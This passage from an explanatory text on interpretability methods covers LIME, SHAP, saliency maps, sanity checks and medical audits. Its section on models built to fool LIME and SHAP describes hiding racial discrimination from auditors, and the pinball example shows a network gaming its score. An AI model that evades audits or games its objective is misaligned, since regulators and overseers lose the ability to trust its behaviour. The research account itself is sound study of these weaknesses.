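Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, took a different approach with LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME fits a simple model that imitates the black box near one case, and the simple model is the explanation:

ξ(x) = the g in G with the smallest L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the black box, x is the case, G is a family of simple models and g is one of them. L measures how badly g imitates f near x, Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, and ξ(x) is the resulting explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues used weighted sums for g, with

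L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

In these formulas, z is an altered copy of x, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which parts of x remain in z. D is the distance between x and z, πₓ(z) is the weight of z in the fit, and σ controls how quickly that weight falls with distance.

To explain how a model classified a document, LIME goes through these steps:

1. It makes thousands of copies of the document, each with some words missing at random.
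2. It asks the model to classify every copy.
3. It gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
4. It selects a small number of words, such as ten, and fits a weighted sum that uses only those.

For a photograph it does the same with patches of similar pixels, which it greys out instead of deleting.

The bank's model has only eight possible combinations, so a program can try them all. If all eight have equal weight, the best-fitting sum is −0.5 + a + b + c.

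| Job | Record | Home | Model's score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2.5 |

The fitted sum is wrong by half a point every time because no weighted sum can represent a bonus that requires two inputs together. It predicts 2.5 for the applicant instead of 3. The slope of 1 for the job means that having a job raises the score by one point, averaged over the other facts.

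These slopes match the Shapley values in this example, but they don't always. If the model were f = abc, which gives one point only to applicants with all three, removal would give each input 1, Shapley values would give each 1/3, and the equally weighted fit would give each 1/4.

The slopes also depend on how LIME weights the combinations. If every missing fact cuts a combination's weight to a third, the slopes for the job and the record rise to 1.5, while the slope for the home stays at 1. As the weight concentrates on the combinations closest to the applicant's, the slopes approach 2, 2 and 1, which are the removal scores. So the job can count for anything between one point and two, depending on a setting that the bank's model doesn't determine.

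*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, 2020) found that 26 methods, including LIME, all simulate the removal of inputs. They differ in how they remove an input, which behaviour of the model they explain, and how they summarise each input's influence. All three calculations for the bank removed a fact by setting it to 0, and all three explained the score. Their answers differ because one measures the drop in score from the full case, another takes an average over orders, and the third uses the slope of a fitted line.

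Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two limits of their method. First, LIME may remove the wrong parts of the input. If a model labels any sepia-toned photograph "retro", for example, greying out patches won't reveal why. Second, if the model doesn't behave much like a weighted sum even near the case being explained, no weighted sum will describe it well. LIME can measure this misfit on its own samples, so a program could show it to the user. In the bank example, a warning that the fit is off by half a point everywhere would be useful.

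LIME was also tested on models simple enough for people to see directly which words mattered. Its explanations recovered more than 90% of those words on average.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

In one of its early successes, LIME found a fault in a model that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The model was 94% accurate on test posts from the same collection, but it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The accuracy score didn't reveal the fault because the test posts had the same headers.

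To see whether people could spot this kind of fault, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately created one like that in Dietterich's story about the tanks. They trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that all the wolves had snow behind them and none of the huskies did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

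The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They looked at ten photographs with the classifier's predictions, eight of which were correct. The classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf, and a wolf without snow for a husky. The researchers asked the students whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. The students then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the patches that had counted towards each prediction, and answered again. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had identified snow or the background as a feature the classifier might be using.

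| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This result supports using explanations as a safety tool, because the students trusted a flawed model less after seeing them. But all the students saw the explanations, so no comparison group simply looked at the photographs a second time. The fault was also very easy to see, and these students knew to look for it. Even so, at least one of the three who still trusted the classifier had mentioned the snow.

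### How SHAP combined the methods

By 2017 there were many attribution methods and little guidance on how to choose between them. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that six of them produce explanations of the same form:

g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + … + φ_M z′_M

Here M is the number of inputs, each z′ᵢ is 1 if input i is present and 0 if absent, φᵢ is that input's score, and φ₀ is the prediction when no inputs are known. The six methods include LIME, Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling method, and two that pass credit backwards through the layers of a neural network.

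Lundberg and Lee listed three properties that such scores should have. The scores and φ₀ should add up to the actual prediction. An absent input should get a score of zero. If the model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before in every combination, its score should not fall. Only Shapley values have all three properties. The equally weighted fit to the bank's model lacks the first, since it adds up to 2.5 instead of 3.

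They called their version SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations. They also found that LIME's procedure produces Shapley values if it drops the complexity penalty and uses the right weights. For a combination with k of the M inputs present, the weight is

π = (M − 1) / [ C(M, k) × k × (M − k) ]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs from M. When k is 0 or M, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite, which forces the fitted sum to be exactly right for the baseline and for the applicant. With three inputs, each of the other six combinations has a weight of 1/3. The best fit to the bank's model is then a + b + c. The missing half point is gone, although the fit is now off by a whole point for four of the other combinations.

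Lundberg and Lee compared their scores with people's intuitions in two small tests. In one, 52 people read about three men who took a quiz and together earned $1 for each question the best scorer got right. The men got 5, 4 and 0 right, so they earned $5. Their Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0, while removing one man at a time would credit the first with $1 and the others with nothing. In the other test, 30 people divided a sickness score between two symptoms. In both, people's answers agreed much better with SHAP than with the alternatives. The tests show that SHAP divides credit the way people do when asked to, but they are not evidence that people who see SHAP scores will understand a model they don't already know.

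### Compared with whom?

Lundberg and Lee's proof of uniqueness applies only once someone has decided what an absent input means. If the bank's baseline is an applicant with a clean payment record but no job or home, the Shapley values change from 1, 1 and 1 to 2, 0 and 1. The record's value is 0 because both applicants have a clean one. Štrumbelj and Kononenko averaged over all possible values of an absent input, which would give 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5. These add up to 2, the difference between her score and the average score of 1.

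None of these answers is wrong. The baseline acts as what Miller calls the foil. But a person who sees only a chart of scores may not know which baseline the program used.

Explaining a prediction gets harder when the inputs are related, as age and years of employment are. To work out what the model would predict from only the fact that an applicant is 20, a program has to fill in her years of employment. It can draw the value from other 20-year-olds or from applicants of all ages. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) compares the two options and finds the first, more realistic one much harder to compute.

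The realistic option can credit inputs that the model ignores. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, demonstrated this with a simple diabetes model that used only three of its ten inputs: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. This version of Shapley values still gave some credit to the other seven, including age and sex. An auditor could easily conclude that the model discriminated by sex when it didn't use sex. They recommended comparing with a single explicit baseline, which always gives unused inputs zero credit, although someone still has to choose the baseline.

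Drawing from everyone avoids that error but produces cases that could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. The training data contains no one like that, so the model's prediction may be meaningless. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) criticises LIME and the usual approximation of SHAP for this, but accepts that artificial cases suit the different aim of learning how a model behaves on all possible inputs. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), members of minority groups often have few similar people in the data, so their LIME scores are especially likely to vary from run to run.

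Averaging can hide the input that decided the outcome. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two inputs, each 0 or 1. If the first is 1, the output is always 1. If the first is 0, the output is 1.5 or −0.5, depending on the second. When both inputs are 1, the first alone guarantees the output, yet it gets a SHAP score of 0 and the second gets 0.25.

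Knowing the first input raises the average output from 0.75 to 1 if the second is unknown, but lowers it from 1.25 to 1 if the second is known. These effects cancel, so Shapley's rule gives the first input no credit. Létoffé and colleagues propose replacing the averages with a logical test of which inputs are enough to guarantee the prediction, and still using Shapley's rule to divide the credit.

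### Models built to mislead

LIME and SHAP both rely on artificial cases, which a dishonest company could exploit. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that discriminated against real people but not on the kind of artificial case these methods generate. They used data on criminal defendants, crime in US communities and German borrowers. Some of the models decided real cases by race alone, and the researchers report that neither method flagged race as important.

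This is a minor problem for an engineer debugging her own model, because nobody is trying to deceive her, but a serious one for a regulator who receives a model from a company with something to hide. The regulator would do better to test the model on real applications, as in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's example of the bank, because discrimination matters only if the model does it on real cases. Researchers have also tried to repair the explanation methods, and *SHLIME* (2025) proposes one defence.

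### Would more income help?

Inferring from a positive score for income that more income would raise the result can be no better than guessing, as Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Many people nevertheless make this inference.

SHAP's scores must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, so if a model has only one input, that input gets the whole difference. Suppose a model uses only income, and it predicts 0.7 for an applicant when the average prediction is 0.5. Her income then scores +0.2, whether the model's output is still rising at her level of income or has peaked and is falling.

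The theorem covers any method whose scores add up in this way and which treats inputs separately when the model does. Suppose someone uses the scores to decide between two claims about the model's behaviour near the applicant, for example that more income would help or that it would hurt. Let specificity be the chance of accepting the first claim when it is true, and sensitivity the chance of accepting the second when *it* is true, each for the least favourable model. Then

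specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A person who ignored the scores and tossed a coin would get 0.5 for both, and the theorem allows no better trade-off. The theorem applies when the model could be any of a rich class of functions, as with neural networks, but not when it is a plain weighted sum, for which the scores are reliable.

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, because a result about the least favourable model might not matter for ordinary ones. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images, and compared the scores with what happened when they changed an input. SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and simple gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in an input, did much better on some of the tables. None of the methods did much better than guessing on images.

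Their remedy is to query the model directly. Anyone who wants to know whether more income would help can raise the income on the application and look at the new score. This takes many more queries when many inputs may matter together. In one of their examples, it takes about 20,000 queries to have a 90% chance of detecting that a fairly smooth model responds to small changes in ten inputs. For one input, their formula gives about the same chance after five queries.

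The theorem therefore rules out one use of SHAP but does not affect how SHAP divides credit. The use it rules out is common. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on patients' survival results. For the bank's applicant, a counterfactual explanation is simpler than any attribution method.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, on ranking inputs by importance. When two inputs carry nearly the same information, as annual income and monthly salary do, equally accurate models can rely on either one. Retraining the bank's model could then reverse their order even though its decisions hardly changed. No ranking can be faithful to each model, stay the same across such models and put every pair of inputs in order. The core proof takes four lines, and a computer has checked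 it. One option is to report the two inputs as tied.

### Where the methods stand now

Ten years after LIME appeared, both it and SHAP are still in use. Létoffé and colleagues, among SHAP's sternest critics, call it ubiquitous. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, rank LIME among the most prominent methods of its kind, but they found so many modified versions, each meant to fix some problem of fidelity or stability, that users have trouble choosing one.

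Attribution methods still often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist so that researchers publish those assumptions along with the scores. This would help an expert reader, but a rejected applicant is unlikely to learn much from a note on the choice of baseline.

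Some of the technical problems are becoming easier to solve. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses large pretrained models of tabular data to estimate the realistic averages that were hard to compute in 2020. Better estimates do not, however, settle whether an input the model ignores should get credit.

Researchers have also begun to apply SHAP to features extracted from a language model's internal activity. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested this on a model that judged whether text was positive or negative. SHAP did not reliably predict which way changing a feature would push the output. The test covered only a few features, so it is weak evidence by itself, but Bilodeau and colleagues had found the same kind of failure with ordinary inputs.

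## What could be seen inside image-recognition networks in 2015?

By 2015 researchers could make two kinds of picture from an image-recognition network. One marked the parts of a photograph that most influenced the network's output. The other showed the sort of pattern that a chosen part of the network responded to. LIME and Shapley values need only a model's inputs and outputs, but making most of these pictures also required the numbers inside the network. The pictures exposed some real faults, but a simple test in 2018 showed that some of the sharpest ones hardly depended on what the network had learned.

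### A big improvement and a strange weakness

Images became the test case because neural networks had suddenly become much better at recognising them. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, where programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories, a neural network won with an error rate of 16.4%, compared with 26.1% for the runner-up. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) quote these figures in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* and add that researchers had little insight into why such networks worked so well, so they had to improve them by trial and error. Explanations are also easy to check on images, because a person can see at once whether an explanation has marked the dog or the carpet.

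The winner was a convolutional network. The first layer of such a network slides small grids of numbers, called filters, across the image, and each filter gives a high value wherever the image matches its pattern. Later layers do the same to the results of earlier ones. Each point where the network calculates a value is called a unit, and the value is called its activation. Many units apply a rule called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

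These networks also had an unexpected weakness. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took photographs that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a chosen wrong answer. The search succeeded on every image they tried, and they made the network label a series of ordinary photographs "ostrich". The altered photographs looked the same as the originals to a person, and the average change was about 0.0065 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1.

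Carefully chosen changes to an image harmed the networks' accuracy far more than random noise did. One network still classified about half of a set of handwritten digits correctly when random noise had made them hardly readable. Chosen changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. Other networks, including ones trained on different examples, also misclassified some of these altered digits. Researchers have worked on attacks and defences ever since, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still treats the problem as general.

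So a network could score very well on a test and still depend on something in the image that people cannot see.

### Which pixels would change the score?

The simplest picture comes from calculus. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from the score S that a network gives to a category, such as "dog", for an image I. The full formula for S is far too complicated to read, but close to one particular photograph I₀ a weighted sum approximates it:

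S(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

The gradient w contains one number for each pixel and colour, which says how fast the score changes as that value changes. The saliency map M takes the largest of the three colour values at each pixel, ignoring plus and minus signs:

M(pixel) = max over colours of |w(pixel, colour)|

Computing the map takes a single backward pass through the network. Training uses the same procedure to work out how to adjust the weights, but here the weights stay fixed.

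A bright pixel on this map is one where a tiny change would alter the score a lot. A viewer will probably think it made the network answer "dog", but part of an image can contribute to that answer and still be dark on the map. Suppose a dog's ear has already raised the score as far as any ear can. A slight change to the ear then doesn't change the score, so the ear is dark, although covering it completely might lower the score a lot.

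The maps do contain some information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 ImageNet contest, although their network had learned only from category labels, not locations. Their error rate was 46.4%, much worse than the winner's 29.9% but better than the 50.0% of their own entry the year before, which had learned from locations.

### Tracing one unit back to the image

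Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know what the units in the middle of a network responded to. Their method, deconvolution, runs the network backwards from one unit:

1. Run a photograph through the network and choose a unit.
2. Set every other activation in that layer to zero.
3. Reverse the layers one at a time, applying each layer's filters in flipped form and removing negative values.
4. Where the network had kept only the largest value in a small region, put the value back where it came from.
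5. Stop on reaching the pixels.

Zeiler and Fergus took the nine images that most strongly activated each feature they examined, and made from each a picture that looks like a fragment of the original photograph. Features in the second layer responded to corners and patches of colour, and those in the third to textures such as mesh. Fourth-layer features responded to dogs' faces and birds' legs, and some in the fifth to whole objects, such as keyboards. One fifth-layer feature puzzled them at first because its nine images seemed to have nothing in common, but the fragments showed that it was responding to the grass in the background.

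Szegedy and colleagues gave a reason to be cautious about calling that feature "the grass detector" or treating the network as a collection of such detectors. They collected the images that most strongly activated a single unit, then those that most strongly activated a random mixture of units. The two collections looked equally coherent. Since a random mixture can also seem to have a theme, finding a theme in one unit's images is weak evidence that the network uses that unit as a separate part.

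The pictures were still useful to engineers. Zeiler and Fergus used them to examine the network that had won in 2012 and saw that its first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between, and that the second layer contained artefacts. They shrank the first filters from 11 pixels across to 7 and moved them in steps of 2 pixels instead of 4. The new network was more accurate, which is better evidence of the pictures' value than their visual appeal.

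In *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues then produced much sharper pictures with guided backpropagation. This method differs from the gradient and deconvolution only in how it handles the signal at a ReLU. The table shows what each method passes back when a signal of +2 or −2 reaches a unit.

| Unit's input on the way forward | Signal coming back | Gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
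|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Positive | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative | +2 | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| Negative | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guided backpropagation lets through the least signal, so it drops everything that counted against the chosen unit. Its pictures often have crisp outlines of eyes, noses and fur, partly because it discards this information. Springenberg and colleagues noted that their method does not compute a true gradient, but viewers naturally take a sharper picture to be a more accurate account of the network.

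### Covering part of the picture

Zeiler and Fergus also used a method that does not require looking inside the network. They slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the network's output at each position, much like removing one input at a time from a bank's model. In a photograph of a pomeranian with a ball, when the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply and the network's answer became "tennis ball".

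This is the easiest of the pictures to interpret, because it shows what happened when somebody changed the image. As with the bank's model, a region can matter even if covering it has no effect. When both of a dog's ears are visible, for example, the network may need only one to recognize the dog. The grey square also creates an artificial case, like those that LIME and SHAP rely on.

Another of their photographs showed a car with writing on it. The strongest feature in the fifth layer responded to the writing, but the network's answer depended most on the wheel, so someone who looked only at a picture of that feature would have explained the decision wrongly.

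### Dividing the score among the pixels

Nine days after the Future of Life Institute announced its grants, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, published a method that divides up the score itself. It begins at the output, whose relevance is the whole score, and hands the relevance down one layer at a time. If unit i has activation aᵢ and feeds unit k through a connection with weight wᵢₖ, its contribution is zᵢₖ = aᵢwᵢₖ. Unit k then passes back

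Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ × zᵢₖ / (sum of all contributions to k)

Each lower unit's relevance is the sum of what it receives from the units above it. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixels' relevances should add up to the score.

Suppose a unit has a relevance of 4 and two inputs. The first has an activation of 3 and a weight of 1, and the second has an activation of 0.5 and a weight of 2, so they contribute 3 and 1. The unit passes back a relevance of 4 × 3/4 = 3 to the first and 4 × 1/4 = 1 to the second. But the gradient is twice as large for the second input, because it depends only on the weights while the unit is active.

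The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If the contributions are 3 and −2.9, their sum is 0.1, and a unit with a total of 4 to pass back would give the inputs 120 and −116. One remedy is to add a constant to the bottom of the fraction. With a constant of 1, the inputs get about 10.9 and −10.5, which are less extreme but no longer add up to 4.

Relevance maps usually have two colours, one for pixels that count towards the answer and one for pixels that count against it. The numbers behind the colours are designed to add up to the score, but Bach and colleagues showed that there is more than one way to do this. They described another rule that keeps the total constant but gives every pixel the same sign as the prediction, so nothing ever seems to count against the answer. As with Shapley values, someone has to decide what a fair division is, though a viewer who knows that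 the numbers add up may assume that the map shows the only correct one.

### Pictures that excite a unit

The methods so far start from a photograph. Researchers could also start from nothing and construct an image that the network would score as highly as possible. Simonyan and colleagues searched for the image I that maximises

S(I) − λ‖I‖²

where the second term penalises extreme pixel values. The result belongs to no particular photograph, so it is closer to a global explanation of what the network associates with a category.

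In June 2015, two groups popularized artificial images that strongly activated units in a network. One group, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, released tools that anyone could use with *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015). According to *A Survey on Understanding, Visualizations, and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), a user could feed in a picture or video, watch the activations in a chosen layer, and see such images for the layer's units.

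In *Inceptionism* (2015), Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka at Google began with random noise and adjusted it until a network gave it a high score for "banana". In a looser version, which became famous as DeepDream, they gave the network an ordinary photograph, picked a layer, and strengthened whatever that layer had detected. A cloud that looked slightly like a bird became more like one on each pass, until the sky contained a detailed bird. Their network had trained mostly on pictures of animals, so it tended to fill clouds with animals.

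Their generated images of dumbbells revealed a possible fault in the network, because every dumbbell had a muscular arm attached. They suggested that the training images might never have shown a dumbbell without someone lifting it. This is a good guess, but they did not report checking it by testing the network on pictures of dumbbells lying on the floor.

Such an image of a banana looks natural partly because Mordvintsev and colleagues required neighbouring pixels to be related, as they are in real photographs. The method worked badly without this requirement, so the image doesn't only reflect what the network learned. An image that strongly activates a unit is also only one example of what the unit responds to. Zeiler and Fergus had made this criticism of an earlier version of the method, which showed the image that activated a unit most but not how far that image could vary before the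 unit stopped responding.

These methods are now called feature visualisation. *Feature Visualization* (2017) distinguishes it from attribution and defines it as generating examples to find out what a network, or part of one, responds to.

### The horse and the copyright tag

The best-known success of relevance maps was exposing a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of photographs. Fisher vector classifiers are an older type of program that computes statistics on many small patches of an image and scores the result. The two did almost equally well on horses, with average precision of 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier.

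The network's relevance map marked the horse, while the older program's marked the bottom left corner of the photograph, which contained a small copyright tag. The photographs came from the website Flickr, and *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that the horse pictures very often had such a watermark.

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) reported that about a fifth of the horse pictures carried the tag. When they cut it out, the older program's score for "horse" fell sharply, while the network's barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older program's answer changed from "car" to "horse". They named the paper after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic around 1900 but was watching people's reactions.

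This is strong evidence because the researchers edited the photographs to test the cause that the map suggested. The ordinary test score could not have revealed the problem, since the test photographs carried the same tags. Apparently nobody had noticed the pattern before in the collection of 9,963 images.

Lapuschkin and colleagues found a similar fault in the neural network, which matters because the program that read the tag was not a neural network and so could not by itself show that the maps can find faults in one. The network accepted only square images, so their software filled in the borders of images with other shapes. Pictures of aeroplanes mostly had plain blue sky at the edges, and the network had learned to use the filled-in borders as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing how the software filled the borders strongly affected the network's output.

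The researchers had missed this when they looked through the maps by eye. They found it only after a program had shrunk the maps to a common size and grouped similar ones together. For the older program's horse pictures, the same process produced four groups:

- horses with riders
- tags on upright pictures
- tags on wide pictures
- hurdles and other riding equipment

A person still had to decide which groups were suspicious, but checking four groups is much easier than checking thousands of maps.

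Their maps also revealed an odd strategy in a network trained to play a pinball video game. The maps did not highlight the flippers at all. The network had learned to nudge the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a scoring switch forever. Like the robot vacuum cleaner that dumps out its dirt and cleans it up again, the network scored very well on the measure its designers had chosen.

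### What happens if someone scrambles the network?

A map that describes what a network has learned should change if the network loses that learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether maps do this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained image network's weights with random numbers in 17 stages, starting at the output and working back towards the image. At each stage they compared new maps with the originals.

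Newer methods include Grad-CAM, from 2016, which uses the last convolutional layer, where each filter produces a coarse grid of activations. It weights each grid by its average effect on the score, adds the grids together and keeps only the positive values. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by the guided backpropagation map to get finer detail. "Gradient × input" multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value. Integrated gradients does something similar, but averages the gradient over a series of images between a blank one and the real one.

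| Map | Effect of scrambling the weights |
|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | Changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changed |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Outline of the object survived, but the plus and minus signs became random |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | Barely changed |

The methods in the bottom row could produce a convincing picture of a bird even after everything the network had learned about birds was erased. An engineer using them to look for a fault in the network would learn mostly about the photograph. Adebayo and colleagues showed that an edge detector, a standard program that outlines sharp transitions in an image without using a model, produces strikingly similar pictures.

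The outlines in the third row survive because the background pixels in a picture of a white digit on black are zero. Multiplying zero by any gradient gives zero, so the shape of the digit appears even if the gradients are random.

This matters for relevance propagation because, in ReLU networks without added constants, one common version gives the same result as gradient × input. In the example above, the inputs had activations of 3 and 0.5 and weights of 1 and 2, and multiplying each activation by its weight gives the same 3 and 1. So a relevance map that outlines a horse is weak evidence that the network recognised the horse. The map of the copyright tag was more informative, since the tag was a small part of a picture full of other edges, and the cut-and-paste experiments confirmed what it showed.

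In their second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training images. The network memorised the wrong labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on its training images, but did no better than guessing on new ones. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it.

### How much does the test prove?

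Adebayo and colleagues pointed out that a network's design affects how it processes images even before training, so a map that ignores the weights might still reveal something about the design. They did not present their results as a verdict on existing methods. Their point is fair, but such a map doesn't help anyone who wants to know what a network has learned.

Another reply is that the maps looked alike partly because of how people display them. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes that for some methods, numerical measures distinguished the trained network's map from the scrambled network's map even though the two looked alike. With integrated gradients, for example, the signs changed completely. Displays that hide the signs conceal this change, so a map with separate colours for positive and negative values would be less misleading.

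The choice of images may also matter. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) returned to the tests with ordinary and guided backpropagation. If every image contains a single object on a plain background, a sensible map can highlight only that object, so sensible maps of two very different networks could look similar. This weakens the label test on digits more than the test on scrambled networks, because a network with random weights has learned nothing for a map to highlight.

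Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a program that used the network's weights to generate meaningless speckles would pass easily. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls passing a necessary condition that even the most naive explanation method should meet. Researchers still use the test as a first check, for example on a new image model in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

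Other tests check more directly whether the marked pixels matter. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, describes one in which researchers delete the pixels a map rates highest, retrain the network and measure how much accuracy falls. Several methods did little better than a random ranking, but later researchers found that filling the gaps with a fixed colour can distort such results. Changes too small to see can also alter the maps, a weakness that Szegedy and colleagues found in the networks themselves.

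### Saliency maps in hospitals

Doctors are among the people most likely to see these maps today. A map laid over an X-ray is supposed to let a radiologist check whether a network has found the disease or is relying on something irrelevant.

Grad-CAM passed the 2018 tests on ordinary photographs, but *xAI-CV* (2025) cites a study of chest X-rays in which common methods, including Grad-CAM, often failed checks of reproducibility or sensitivity to the network's weights. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists judged five maps for a muscle disease. The maps drew attention to regions of interest, but none of the radiologists agreed that they were specific, which is striking even for a small group.

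A saliency map that misses a tumour may be a poor description of a good network, or an accurate description of a network that relies on the wrong thing. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), an audit of mammography, therefore tests three things separately: whether the map finds the cancer more often than chance, whether it marks the pixels the network uses, and whether the network relies on the cancer at all. It also compares dense and less dense breasts, because cancers are harder to see in dense tissue and less reliable maps there would affect the patients who most need help.

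The most direct evidence on safety comes from Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*. They trained two networks on chest X-rays from one hospital and examined 303,768 decisions by each network, at that hospital and at two other sites, in the United States and Vietnam. Grad-CAM located the abnormality at most 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for radiologists.

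They then tested whether the maps could help catch the networks' mistakes. They already had an error detector based on the network's confidence, and they added a measure of how strongly each map concentrated on the relevant part of the chest. A detector scores 0.5 for guessing and 1 for ranking every error as more suspicious than every correct decision. Adding the maps never raised the score by more than 0.011. For one network, the link between a well-placed map and a correct answer reversed between hospitals, so adding the maps made the detector worse.

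Chapagai and colleagues conclude that hospitals should base their monitoring on the network's confidence instead. At least for catching individual errors, this supports the approach of the 2015 grants for systems that detect when they are likely to be wrong. The horse classifier's developers had a different task. They were looking for one shortcut that affected hundreds of pictures, and they could edit those pictures to check what they had found. A radiologist with one patient's X-ray usually can't look for a pattern across many images or edit them to test it.

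## Could a model be made simple enough to read directly?

For data in tables, such as loan applications and patient records, people can often train a model simple enough to read from start to finish. It might be a short list of rules, or a set of curves with one for each input. People can then read how the model makes decisions instead of using a post-hoc method to estimate it. This approach works less well for photographs, and researchers have not managed to make it work for large language models.

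### Pneumonia and asthma

In the mid-1990s, a US project on cost-effective health care tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and spares them hospital infections.

Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight models, including logistic regression, a neural network and a set of learned rules. They used the records of 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals. About 11% of the patients had died. Each record contained 46 facts, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient had asthma. They trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

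The researchers had each model pick the patients it rated most likely to survive, then counted how many of those had died. When each model picked about 30% of the patients, fewer than 1.5% of those picked had died. Even at 60%, the eight models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other. Cooper and colleagues estimated that reliably distinguishing any of the other models from logistic regression would take at least 27,000 cases. They also called the network's black-box nature a weakness, because it was hard to see what the network had learned or to add medical knowledge that the data lacked.

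The network did better on another measure, the AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the network scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on these patients, and 0.86 compared with 0.77 on another of the project's datasets. That made it a strong candidate for a clinical trial. A later paper from the project, *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (2005), stressed how important it was to find the most accurate models possible.

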